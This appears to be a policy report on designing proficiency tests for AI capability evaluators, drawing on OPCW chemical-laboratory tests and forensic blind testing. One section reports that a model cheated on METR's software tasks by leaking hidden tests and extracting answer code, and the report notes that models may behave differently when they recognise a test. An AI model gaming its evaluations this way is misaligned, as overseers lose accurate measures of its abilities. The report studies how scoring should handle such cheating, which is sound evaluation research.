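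Even 200 tasks may be more than an organiser can assemble for the capabilities that governments worry about most. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures software ability with 228 tasks, and according to The Decoder only five of them are meant to take a person 16 hours or more. Tasks of that length are presumably expensive to write, and the organiser has to keep replacing them as they leak.

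### Using the same tasks

The calculation above assumed that each side drew its own tasks. If the participant and the organiser work on the same 100 tasks, many of their results will match, because both will solve the easy tasks and fail the hopeless ones. Only the tasks where their results differ contribute to the gap.

Let $b$ be the share of tasks that the organiser solved and the participant didn't, and $c$ the share where it was the other way round. The gap is $b - c$, and its standard error is

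$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The gap is 10 points in each row of the following table. What changes is how often the results differ.

| Organiser alone solved | Participant alone solved | Standard error with 100 tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 7.0 points | 385 |
| 15% | 5% | 4.4 points | about 150 |
| 10% | 0% | 3.0 points | about 70 |

The top row describes two independent sets of results, so sharing tasks gains nothing. This is unlikely, since some tasks are harder than others. The middle row is more plausible, and its gap is 2.3 standard errors with only 100 tasks. The bottom row describes a participant that solved only tasks that the organiser also solved. Pairing could therefore cut the cost of a round by more than half, but we would need some results to estimate the saving. A pilot round with friendly evaluators could provide them.

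An organiser could also ask for several attempts at each task. With ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks on both sides, the luck of individual attempts contributes at most about 2.2 points to the standard error, so a 10-point gap would be clear for those tasks. But the organiser wants to measure the evaluator's general skill, and an evaluator whose prompts happened to suit those 100 tasks might do worse on the next hundred. One attempt at each of 1,000 new tasks would measure general skill much better for the same price, about $10,000 a side at $10 an attempt, but the organiser would need to have that many new tasks.

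### Who has to prove what

When a significance test decides who passes, a round with fewer tasks is easier to pass because the test is less likely to find a difference, and with few enough tasks everybody passes. An evaluator ten points behind would usually pass a round of 100 separate tasks, and its government could accurately say that the test had found no significant difference.

The organiser could instead require evaluators to prove that they are good enough. It might pass only those whose results rule out, at the 5 percent level, a shortfall of 10 points or more. With 100 separate tasks, an evaluator exactly as good as the best known methods would pass only about 42 percent of the time. It would need about 297 tasks to pass 80 percent of the time. A government is unlikely to accept a test that its excellent evaluator fails more often than not, so the organiser has to settle the number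 of tasks before the pass mark.

Laboratories that measure quantities, such as pesticide residues in food, have a standard way of scoring that might suit AI. The organiser sets an assigned value $x_{pt}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{pt}$ that represents acceptable variation, and a laboratory that reports $x$ receives

$$z = \frac{x - x_{pt}}{\sigma_{pt}}$$

*Determination of Fluorinated Pesticide Residues and Their Selected Transformation Products* describes a European scheme in which a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, a score of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable, and anything in between is questionable. Participants tested tomatoes, and the laboratory behind the study did well, though it scored 1.9 for one compound, close to the limit of 2.

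For an AI round, the organiser might set $x_{pt}$ at 60 percent and $\sigma_{pt}$ at 5 percentage points. A participant with 50 percent gets a z-score of $-2$, which is just acceptable, and one with 45 percent gets $-3$ and fails. An evaluator that scores well above 60 percent shouldn't lose marks the way a tomato laboratory would, because its result suggests that the reference value was too low, though the result would still need checking.

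Unlike a bare significance test, this requires the organiser to decide how large a shortfall matters, but the score is still noisy. With 100 tasks, chance alone gives the participant's score a standard error of 5 points, which is one unit of $z$ here. An evaluator that deserves $-2$ would score below $-3$ in roughly one round out of six. The OPCW's letter grades would have the same uncertainty but hide it. A scheme could reasonably report the score with its margin of error and base decisions on three rounds combined, which would cut the margin by about 40 percent.

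### When the model cheats

An evaluator can also overstate what a model can do, most easily by counting successes that the model got by cheating. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The model's time horizon varied enormously across the three ways METR tried of handling the cheating attempts.

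| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and attempts. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and METR doesn't trust its tasks for measurements anywhere near 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released several months earlier. To judge whether the model was far ahead of others, METR relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on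 the long-term trend, and concluded that it wasn't.

Two evaluators with different rules could therefore get results on opposite sides of a threshold of, say, 24 hours, even if they agree on everything that happened in the test. The choice of rule can also decide a proficiency grade. Suppose eight of the participant's 50 successes in the earlier example were cheats. If the organiser counts them as failures, the participant scores 42 percent, which is 2.6 standard errors below the reference value. If it leaves them out, the participant scores 42 of 92, or 46 percent, which is 2.0 below. If it counts them as successes, the gap is the original 1.4. The organiser has to choose a rule before the round and apply it to its own reference value as well, or the comparison is meaningless.

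METR's usual rule matches the OPCW's rule that a laboratory fails if it names a real impurity after misreading its data. A model that reads the answer from a hidden file hasn't shown any skill either. Cheating is harder to define in hacking tests, because finding an unexpected way into the target is the ability the evaluator is testing for, while breaking into the scoring program is not. The organiser would have to specify which machines count as the target.

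It would probably be a mistake to copy the OPCW's rule that a single false positive earns an F. An OPCW laboratory reports a handful of chemicals and can check each one thoroughly. An AI evaluator may report hundreds of successes by a model that is good at hiding what it did, so even a careful evaluator will mistake a few cheats for real successes. If one such mistake meant failure, evaluators would protect themselves by leaving out every doubtful success, and their reports would understate what models can do, which is the error the scheme exists to prevent.

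A smaller penalty would be better. Suppose an evaluator gains one point for each genuine success it reports and loses $k$ points for each cheat it reports as genuine. If it thinks that a success is genuine with probability $q$, reporting it pays when

$$q - k(1 - q) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$, an evaluator should report anything more likely genuine than not, and with $k = 4$, only what it is at least 80 percent sure of. The OPCW's F is like a very large $k$. The organiser should choose a small $k$ where missing a dangerous ability is the worse mistake, though a state whose model might cross the line would no doubt argue for a large one. The organiser could then plant impossible tasks among the others to measure separately how well each evaluator catches cheating.

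How often a model cheats also depends partly on the evaluator. METR believes that the prompts in its software and the exact wording of the instructions can change this rate. An evaluator that explains the rules clearly may get more honest solutions from the same model, and deserves credit for that. But if an evaluator puts half of the solution in the prompt, the result is a different kind of false positive, because some of the skill is the evaluator's.

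An organiser would also need the right to publish a result as unflattering as this one. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight. The OPCW gives participants two weeks to object, then publishes their grades whether or not they accept them.

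### Fixed or free budgets

The OPCW sets the time limit and leaves nearly every other choice to the laboratory. Livermore can put 20 scientists on a test. In the round that Konopski and colleagues describe, just two inspectors and a technician did the OPCW Laboratory's parallel analysis, and their findings matched the list of spiking chemicals. More staff and better instruments surely help, but only up to a point, because there are seven correct answers to find.

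With AI, scores can keep rising as evaluators spend more tokens. The illustrative model from earlier solves 17.5 percent of its hacking tasks at 10 million tokens per attempt and 30 percent at 50 million. An evaluator whose better prompts add 6 points at any budget, but who can afford only 10 million tokens per attempt, would get 23.5 percent. A less skilled evaluator with 50 million would get 30 percent. If the scheme let everyone spend freely, it would reward the richest institute, and a small country's evaluator might reasonably decide not to enter.

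A fixed budget of 10 million tokens would put the two in the right order, at 23.5 and 17.5 percent. To be confident of a gap that small, the organiser would need about 700 separate tasks for each, or fewer if they shared tasks. But a fixed budget can be set too low. McFadyen and colleagues' models kept improving on hacking tasks well past 10 million tokens, so evaluators tested at that limit would be practising for an attacker who stops early. A low limit would also give no credit for methods that help only in long attempts, such as giving the model a good way to summarise its earlier work.

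Tokens per attempt also do not measure all the computing power an evaluator uses. Evaluators may use more before the attempts begin, by training the model further or by trying fifty prompts and submitting the best. A fair limit would have to include this computing power. Such a limit is easy to enforce if evaluators work on the organiser's computers but hard if they use their own. Some governments would insist on using their own computers, since their methods may be secret.

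The organiser could partly solve this problem by having every participant run its attempts up to 50 million tokens and record how many tokens the model had used when it first solved each task. A single run would then give a score for every smaller budget too. The organiser could grade everyone at 10 million tokens, to compare skill on equal terms, and publish the scores at 50 million for governments that want to know what a determined attacker could do. The scores at the smaller budget might be slightly low, because a model told that it has 50 million tokens may use them less sparingly. At AISI's average cost, one attempt at each of 385 tasks would come to about $3,850 per participant, which a common fund could probably cover for every institute in the scheme.

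The test also needs a time limit, since an evaluator with three months could wait for somebody else to publish the method it needs. Fifteen days might be about right for prompting and tools, but tight for an institute that has to train the model and then run several hundred long attempts on a small number of chips. The clock would start when each evaluator received the model, as it does with the OPCW's samples, and an evaluator that finished late would get no score. In each of the OPCW's fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh rounds, one laboratory got an F because its report was late.

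## Checking that test performance matches everyday work

The OPCW gives laboratories plenty of notice before a test. In the fifty-eighth round, it called for nominations about three months before it planned to send the samples. A laboratory could use that time to calibrate its instruments, stock up on reference compounds and keep its best chemists free. An A earned after such preparation shows what the laboratory can do at its best, which may be better than its everyday work.

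A gap between test performance and everyday work probably matters less for the OPCW than it sounds. Authentic samples are rare, and a government whose laboratory is checking an alleged nerve agent attack will assign its best people, as it would for a proficiency test. An AI evaluator is more like a hospital laboratory, because new models keep arriving and staff have to fit evaluations in around other work. The most useful evidence therefore comes from fields with a lot of routine work, where researchers have sent laboratories test samples both openly and disguised as routine ones.

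### The same sample, announced and disguised

*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains how an announced test can make a laboratory look better than it is. A laboratory that normally measures each sample once may measure a test sample several times and report the average. If its errors are random, averaging four measurements halves the typical error. Some laboratories may also stop other work and recalibrate their instruments for a test, though the evidence for this is anecdotal.

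In *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples* (LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues, 1977), hospitals and methadone centres sent their laboratories urine containing drugs as though it came from patients. The laboratories also received identical samples by post as part of an announced test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratories missed drugs more often in the disguised samples, and also more often reported drugs that were not there.

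Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent both open and blind test samples to 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. Again the laboratories apparently missed more drugs in the blind samples than in the open ones. But Davis and colleagues had significant difficulty running the blind tests and comparing the results with those of the open tests.

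The clearest numbers come from Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*. They sent blood containing known amounts of lead to up to 42 clinical laboratories, once openly and once disguised as patients' samples. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10 percent of the target, whichever was greater. The laboratories' results were unacceptable for 4.5 percent of the open samples and 17.7 percent of the disguised ones.

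In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on open and blind samples. Seven of the 22 passed the open test but would have failed on their blind results. Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60 percent of laboratories make special efforts on open samples, but that most of the differences are too small to matter to patients. The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for its cause, because disguising the blind samples may have introduced errors.

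The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a similar pilot with laboratories that measure lead in dust and paint, described in its *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001). Twelve of the laboratories' customers slipped test samples into their ordinary batches over three rounds. The samples came from the same stock as those in a recent announced test, in which every participating laboratory had acceptable results. In the pilot, 29 results, about 11 percent, fell outside that test's limits.

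Luck is an unlikely explanation. Each laboratory analysed only one sample of each type in the announced test, roughly 30 results in all. If each result had an independent 11 percent chance of failing, all 30 would pass about 3 percent of the time ($0.89^{30} \approx 0.03$). A better objection is that staff had to move the disguised samples into the customers' own containers, which may have affected some of them. The pilot was also a burden to organise, because many of the customers EPA approached were small and EPA had to reimburse participants for the analysis.

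### Houston's invented cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, has run blind tests of its own analysts since 2015. Its quality division invents cases and submits them as ordinary police evidence. Staff use a website to generate a suspect's name, choose a real street address and get a case number from the police records system. Police officers let the division submit requests in their names, and the division then tells the officer so that he doesn't reveal the test if an analyst calls with a question. By 2018 the center aimed for blind cases to equal 5 percent of each section's casework.

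The table gives Hundl and colleagues' figures. The cases run from September 2015 to December 2018, and the costs are for 2018.

| Section | Blind cases completed | Spotted by analysts | Supplies for blind cases | Announced tests bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | $28,901 | $1,765 |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | $165 | $3,060 |
| Fingerprints | 141 | 4 | $20 | $6,060 |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | $0 | $2,245 |
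| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | $0 | $8,262 |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | $599 | $6,615 |

The managers of the firearms section also arranged 40 checks in which a second examiner worked without seeing the first one's conclusions, but these examiners knew about the arrangement. Hundl and colleagues include these checks in their total of 901 completed cases, all with satisfactory results. Excluding them and the 51 cases that analysts recognized as tests leaves 810. With no failures in 810 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

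However, "satisfactory" was a fairly lenient standard. In one case an analyst captured only some of the text messages on a phone, and in another two people missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. Neither case was recorded as a failure, though the laboratory changed its procedures after both.

Firearms examiners could also answer "inconclusive" without penalty. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 blind cases up to June 2021 in which examiners never wrongly matched two items or wrongly excluded a match. But the examiners called 40 percent of the comparisons inconclusive, including 74 percent of those where the items came from different guns. The laboratory deliberately made some cases hard, so this rate may be higher than in real work.

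Houston's analysts also take announced tests, but Hundl and colleagues don't compare the two sets of results. The programme is therefore good evidence that blind testing is feasible, but it provides little evidence of how misleading grades on announced tests are. Supplies for the blind tests cost about $30,000 in 2018, slightly more than the announced tests. Labour is extra, and Hundl and colleagues think a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

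### Disguised samples in anti-doping

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) makes satisfactory results in its testing scheme a condition of accreditation. According to Meija and Barroso (2023), in *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework*, each year it sends three rounds of five announced samples, and anti-doping organisations deliver five more that look exactly like athletes' samples. (WADA calls the announced samples "blind", because laboratories don't know what is in them, and the disguised ones "double-blind".)

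Meija and Barroso give no error rates or costs for the disguised samples, so the scheme mainly shows that an international body can make blind tests a condition of staying accredited. They report that none of the 1,350 numerical results from one announced round in 2023 had a z-score of 3 or more in either direction. If the scores had followed a normal distribution, about four would have been that extreme. Meija and Barroso take this as a sign that the scoring is too lenient.

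Five disguised samples a year are also too few to detect occasional mishandling reliably. If a laboratory mishandles one routine sample in ten, the chance that at least one of the five exposes the problem is $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$.

### What an AI team could do differently in a test

An AI evaluator could easily test more thoroughly in a proficiency round than in its ordinary work. Suppose it allows 50 million tokens per attempt in the round but only 10 million in its ordinary work, because nobody checks the ordinary work. The illustrative model from earlier succeeds 30 percent of the time with the larger budget and 17.5 percent with the smaller one. If the threshold is 20 percent, the evaluator's everyday method would clear a model that the method that earned its grade would have caught.

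Fixing the token budget in the round would remove only part of the problem. The evaluator could still put its best people on the reference model for the whole 15 days, then give the next real model to a junior colleague for three days. The effect could also be worse than in chemistry, where extra care with a blood sample mostly reduces errors in both directions. Extra work on a model mostly raises its score, so careless routine work would tend to understate what models can do. No one appears to have measured the gap between test and routine performance for AI evaluators.

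An evaluator may do a hurried job because the developer allowed too little time. Kalkar and colleagues note reports of developers demanding "razor-thin" turnaround times from outside evaluators. An evaluator that had 15 days in the proficiency round but gets four from a developer will do worse on the real model, however conscientious it is.

### Putting disguised models in the queue

Kalkar and colleagues propose that, where feasible, those who test evaluators should place simulated cases in the evaluators' routine work without telling them which cases are simulated. This would help show whether the skill an evaluator demonstrated in a test carries over to its everyday work. They take the idea from forensic science and don't describe how to do it with an AI model.

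The organiser would need a developer's help, much as Houston needed the police. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a model from an unknown company would stand out. The developer would have to submit the reference model under its own name, with the usual documents and access and a plausible release date. A few of its staff would have to know it was a test so that they could answer the evaluator's questions consistently.

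The model would have to be new to the evaluator and about as capable as the developer's real ones. The developer could supply an unreleased version of its own model, perhaps one saved late in training. Secretariat staff would have to spend weeks eliciting its abilities to get a reference value before anyone submitted it. The developer may not want to give them that much access to a model it is still working on.

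Evaluators would probably recognise some of these models as tests from small details. Houston's analysts spotted test cases when the handwriting on a form was too neat, several kits had consecutive case numbers, or an examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. An AI evaluator might notice that the documents closely follow those for an earlier model, or hear from a friend at the company that no release is planned. Gossip is a serious risk because evaluators and frontier company staff overlap so much.

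Houston gives a coffee-shop gift card to analysts who correctly identify a blind case and explain how they did it, and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. An AI scheme could ask evaluators to report which models they suspect are tests when they submit their results, before they learn which ones are. It could then exclude any they identified correctly from grading. The models may also recognise a test and behave differently, whether or not the evaluator suspects one.

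A disguised model could also cause a false alarm. If it scored above the threshold, the evaluator's report might lead its government to warn a rival about a model that nobody intends to release. To prevent this, an official would have to know about the test and stop the report in time, which adds another person who might leak the secret.

Each evaluator would receive few disguised models. If an evaluator tests 30 models a year, Houston's target of 5 percent comes to one or two. With two a year, an evaluator that cut corners on half of its ordinary work would have a 75 percent chance of being careless with at least one of them, but one that cut corners on a fifth of its work would have only a 36 percent chance. Two tests are too few to base a grade on, but they might still improve behaviour. Parsons and colleagues suggest that even occasional blind tests may deter laboratories from treating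 test samples more carefully than other samples, and an evaluator that can't tell which model is the fake has a reason to take all of them seriously.

### Reviewing completed evaluations

The organiser could learn much of the same without disguising anything, by reviewing the evaluator's past work. Kalkar and colleagues propose reviews modelled on those of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the work of company auditors in the United States. The reviews would cover some evaluations chosen at random, some with serious consequences and some that have drawn credible complaints. The reviewers would accept the work, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the evaluator would have to reanalyse the evidence or do more testing at its own expense.

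For elicitation, the natural comparison is with the same evaluator's records from its last proficiency round. Reviewers could check how many tokens it allowed per attempt each time, how many prompts it tried, how many days its staff worked and whether it trained the model further. A large difference would be easy to see. Reviewers could do this for many evaluations a year at little cost, provided that evaluators kept complete records. (A state's evaluator might falsify them, but that is a different problem from cutting corners.)

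Records are less useful for judging the quality of the prompting, so reviewers should rerun part of the work for a few evaluations. They could apply the evaluator's method from the proficiency round to the real model and compare the result with the evaluator's original score on the same tasks. On the earlier assumption about how often two sets of results differ, about 150 shared tasks would be enough to detect a gap of 10 points. One attempt at each would cost about $1,500 at AISI's average price. If the score rose by 10 points, the evaluator had known a better method and hadn't used it. The check needs no reference value because it compares the evaluator's everyday work with its own best work.

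The main difficulty is access. The developer would have to keep the tested version available for months, and the evaluator would have to share its methods with the reviewers, which some governments would resist. A method tuned to the reference model may also work poorly on the real one, so a rerun that finds no gap is only weak evidence that the evaluator did its best.

### Requiring a minimum effort

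Besides the evaluator's settings, each report could state how much effort went into the evaluation, including the number of prompts tried, the staff time and how long the developer gave access. Kalkar and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators record a plan before testing, document later changes, and report which conditions they didn't test and how limits on access affected the findings. They would also allow a finding of insufficient evidence, so that a developer couldn't gain by withholding information.

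An AI agreement could go further and set a minimum amount of testing. An evaluator that did less could still report that a model is above the threshold, because a model that succeeds with little testing has still shown the capability, but it couldn't report that the model is below it. A developer that allowed only four days would then risk getting no clearance, which should encourage it to allow more time.

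A fixed minimum level of effort would soon be out of date, and many evaluators would do no more than it required. It may be better to tie the minimum to each evaluator's last proficiency round, for example by requiring three quarters of the staff time and computing it used there. An evaluator that spent 40 staff days on the round would then have to spend at least 30 on every model it cleared. Whether it responded by working harder on ordinary models or by putting less effort into the test, its grade would better reflect its everyday work.

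This would take a lot of staff time. Thirty models a year at 30 staff days each come to 900 days, or about four people working full time, and a small institute might have to put less effort into the proficiency test and accept a worse grade. The scheme would probably have to exempt minor updates to models the evaluator had already tested thoroughly. The evaluator should decide what counts as minor, because a developer in a hurry would be tempted to call most of its releases minor.

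## Revising methods between tests

An evaluator that works as hard on every model as it does in a test can still fall behind, because others keep finding better ways to prompt models and equip them with tools. The OPCW's laboratories have a milder form of this problem, because states add chemicals to the treaty's lists, instruments improve, and some reference data turn out to be wrong. The OPCW keeps laboratories up to date through a shared database, a manual edited in Helsinki and the tests themselves, which change at very different speeds.

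### The reference database

A chemist who suspects a compound is in a sample needs a reliable measurement of that compound for comparison. The OPCW Central Analytical Database holds such measurements, and a Validation Group of specialists nominated by their governments checks them. Under the OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2023), a laboratory submits its data with a description of its instrument and settings. At least three specialists in the technique review the data, then discuss their differences until they agree. The group sends the data it accepts to the Director-General, who asks the Executive Council to approve them. The group can remove a poor entry if the database has a better one for the same chemical. Otherwise, a laboratory has to measure the chemical again.

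The group meets twice a year, and held its sixty-second meeting on 2 and 3 September 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. Once the Council approves data, laboratories get them fairly quickly. It approved one batch on 8 October 2024, and the OPCW (2025) released a version containing it three months later. The OPCW (2024) had released the previous version in May 2024, and the OPCW released another in January 2026. (It still offers the database on DVD and USB stick.)

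Some data take far longer to reach the Council. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixtieth Meeting of the Validation Group* (2025), the group was reviewing about 350 sets of data on chemicals outside the treaty's schedules, which it had evaluated but never sent for approval. It had first looked at some of them at its twenty-second to thirtieth meetings. At two meetings a year, even the thirtieth would have been about 15 years earlier. Politics may explain part of the delay, since inspectors can use data on these chemicals at a site only if the inspected state agrees.

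This backlog included N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine, over which nine laboratories lost a point in the fifty-eighth test. In September 2025, about five weeks before the test samples were due to go out, the group recommended adding another kind of measurement for it. But the database had held the chemical's mass spectrum since 2018, and a better database could not have fixed the laboratories' own weak data.

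At the same meeting, the group recommended 29 mass spectra and 29 chromatography measurements for members of one family of nerve agents. States had added the family to Schedule 1 after the Salisbury poisoning, and the controls had taken effect more than five years before the meeting. The family covers so many compounds that the OPCW will probably never have data on all of them.

### The Helsinki manual

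Laboratories also need procedures for preparing and analysing samples. The Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention (VERIFIN), at the University of Helsinki, coordinates a collection of recommended procedures known as the Blue Book. According to the *Blue Book*, VERIFIN published 22 such books between 1977 and 1994, while states were negotiating the Convention and preparing for it to take effect. The last contained recommended procedures, which VERIFIN modernised in 2011, 2017 and 2023. The 2023 edition has 1,293 pages, and anyone can download it.

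More than seventy authors and reviewers from 22 laboratories worked on the 2011 and 2017 editions, according to the University of Helsinki's *The New Blue Book*. Contributors to the 2023 edition include both of China's designated laboratories and several American ones, but no Russian ones.

A manual that so many laboratories must agree on tends to include methods only after they have become good practice. The chapter on biomedical samples first appeared in 2017, a year after the OPCW's first official biomedical test. New methods usually start in research. For example, *Interlaboratory development and proposition for a new quality control sample* (Sade, Delaporte and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new sample for checking instruments used in chemical forensics, which traces where a chemical came from. The sample would include compounds near the lowest concentrations the instruments can detect.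 The paper left large-scale validation to future exercises, and in September 2025 the Validation Group recommended keeping forensic data out of the database for the time being.

### Adding a new kind of test

The OPCW began practice exercises with biomedical samples, such as blood and urine, in 2009, according to the news site CBRNE Central. It held five before the first official test in 2016. Laboratories get less material in these tests than in the environmental ones, and the samples take more preparation.

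The OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (Conference decision C-20/DEC.5, 2015) created a separate designation. A laboratory must take one test a year and have two As, or an A and a B, on its last two tests. A C, a D or two Bs in a row leads to suspension, and a laboratory that reports a false positive loses its designation. A laboratory with a C needs two more tests to recover, which takes two years, compared with about a year and a half in the environmental programme.

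The Conference also made it easier to start. The Director-General could provisionally designate a laboratory that got an A in its first test. The Secretariat accepted unaccredited analytical methods as long as the laboratory's accreditation covered how it handled and documented samples. An AI scheme could begin similarly. Nobody can yet accredit an institute's skill at elicitation, but an accreditation body could check how the institute stores models and keeps records, and the institute could receive provisional status after one good grade.

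Biotoxins, poisons that living things produce, have taken longer, and after ten years there is still no official test for them. The OPCW ran seven exercises between 2016 and 2022, then a trial test on saxitoxin from August 2024 to March 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Participants analysed spiked apple juice and algal medium and earned 23 As, a B, a D and an F, according to an OPCW (2025) presentation. The second trial, on ricin, ended in March 2026 with 21 As, three Bs and two Ds (OPCW, 2026). Participants agreed on the procedures beforehand, and the results did not affect designation.

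One reason is probably that saxitoxin is a small molecule and ricin a large one, so laboratories need very different techniques for them. The presentation includes a recommendation that the OPCW consider letting laboratories seek designation for one or the other. The slow pace also has some benefit, since a badly designed official test could lead to good laboratories being suspended.

| Change | Time |
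|---|---|
| New versions of the biomedical test procedures | Issued the month the 2025 test began |
| New release of the database | 8 to 12 months after the previous one |
| New edition of the Blue Book | 6 years after the previous one |
| Biomedical tests | 7 years from first exercise to first official test |
| Biotoxin tests | 10 years so far, with no official test |

The OPCW is fastest when the Secretariat can act alone. It revised all four of its working documents for the tenth biomedical test on 11 and 12 February 2025 (OPCW, 2025). That test used two nerve agents of the type involved in the Salisbury poisoning and a breakdown product of each. Changing the chemicals added to samples is probably the quickest way to make laboratories learn about new ones, because they know the next samples may contain them.

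If a scheme for accrediting AI evaluators took seven years to add a test for a new danger, each leading developer would release about 42 models before the test was added, at a rate of one every two months.

### Whether tests improve the best laboratories

A test can help a weak laboratory catch up with what others already know how to do, and it can push the best laboratories to find better methods. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger.

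Biomedical test results over time suggest that the results meetings and remedial reports help weak laboratories. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2020) lists 18 designated laboratories. Nine of the 24 laboratories that took the 2025 test for a grade were apparently not among them. Eight of the nine got an A, including laboratories in Iran, Hungary and Japan. The ninth, in Morocco, missed all four spiking chemicals and reported two that weren't in the samples.

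Some of those eight may have been good in 2020 but lacked accreditation or a second grade. The OPCW also offers training outside the tests. Its 2026 programme included an online course on proficiency testing and laboratory courses in South Africa, India, Finland and Spain. According to the OPCW (2025), the Secretariat also saw laboratories improve over seven years of biotoxin exercises, but training accompanied those exercises too.

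Romania's suspended environmental laboratory was one of the eight, so a good biomedical grade doesn't mean that a laboratory has caught up in everything.

Environmental grades show no clear improvement, but they depend too much on the difficulty of each round to show whether performance changed. The record on false positives looks a little better. Laboratories reported seven in the fifty-first test (OPCW, 2022) and none in the fifty-eighth, but a single careless laboratory could have accounted for most of the seven.

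Grades can hardly show whether the best laboratories are improving, because A is the highest grade. Livermore had earned eight As in a row by its fifteenth year as a certified laboratory, according to LLNL's *FSC earns 8th straight A in OPCW tests*. If its chemists had found a method ten times as sensitive in that period, their next grade would still have been an A. The 18 laboratories designated for biomedical work in 2020 had scored 34 As and two Bs over the previous two tests.

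A hard test can still produce new knowledge by accident, as when Livermore's chemists found the faulty library entry while working on the fifty-fourth test. AI tests could do this more regularly, because an evaluator that beats the reference value has found something the organiser didn't know. The organiser can then raise the standard for the next round.

### How fast elicitation improves

To decide how often to test, the organiser would need to know how many points per month improvements in the best methods add to an unchanged model's score. Nobody seems to have published this figure. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a fixed set of models gains from larger token budgets, but not how long evaluators took to start using such budgets. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR in which, on certain tasks, changes in elicitation made a much bigger difference than changes of model version,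 but this doesn't show how quickly elicitation improved.

Public benchmark records can't fill the gap, because scores rise when developers release better models as well as when testers improve. Even careful work has difficulty separating the two. In one example, Gringras and Salahshoor start with a published score of 80.8 percent on a software benchmark and estimate that about 12 percent of the original capability would remain after nine successive steps to weaker conditions. But they acknowledge that four of the steps also change the model in a way the labels don't suggest. The step labelled as a change of scaffold, the software that lets a model work through a task, keeps only 53 percent and also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those four steps alone would reduce the score to 29 percent of its starting value, so the example doesn't show how much of the loss is due to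 elicitation.

In their main study, they used a language model to identify 18,574 academic papers that tested other language models in medicine, law, coding, education or science. They then compared each tested model with the best one available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by 4.07 points a year.

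The 10.45-point gap is probably too high. Only 18.4 percent of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor examined stated when the testing took place, so they had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that did state a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may be more likely to use a recent model, so the true gap could lie between the two figures. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with a better model, and they don't claim that any particular paper reached the wrong conclusion.

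A national evaluator would have less of this problem, because it tests whatever model a developer submits. The papers' neglect of elicitation is more relevant to its work. Only 21.2 percent of the full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, reported whether reasoning was switched on. Nobody has done a similar count for government institutes. If their reports were equally vague, an outsider couldn't tell whether a low score came from the model or from the settings.

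An AI scheme could measure how fast elicitation methods improve. The organiser would keep a few reference models unchanged and run the best current methods on each every few months, using new tasks of similar difficulty and the same amount of computing. Apart from chance, any rise in the score would be due to better elicitation. The reference models should vary in age, since people may stop developing methods that suit an old model. Trying twenty configurations was estimated earlier to cost $200,000, so measuring three models four times a year would cost about $2.4 million a year. The organiser could reduce this by trying only methods that had appeared since the last measurement.

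### How often to test

Let $g$ be the number of points that the best methods add each month to a fixed model's score. Suppose that an evaluator is fully up to date on the day of a test, then learns nothing until it gets the results of the next one. If the tests are $T$ months apart and results take $R$ months, by then the evaluator has fallen behind by

$$g(T + R)$$

The lag can reach $17g$ with a test every 12 months and results 5 months later, but only $4g$ with a test every 3 months and results 1 month later. If the evaluator uses each set of results to catch up with the methods that were current on the test day, it starts each cycle $gR$ behind, so its average lag is $g(R + T/2)$.

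| Schedule | Months between tests | Months to results | Longest lag | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 12 | 5 | $17g$ | $11g$ |
| Half-yearly | 6 | 5 | $11g$ | $8g$ |
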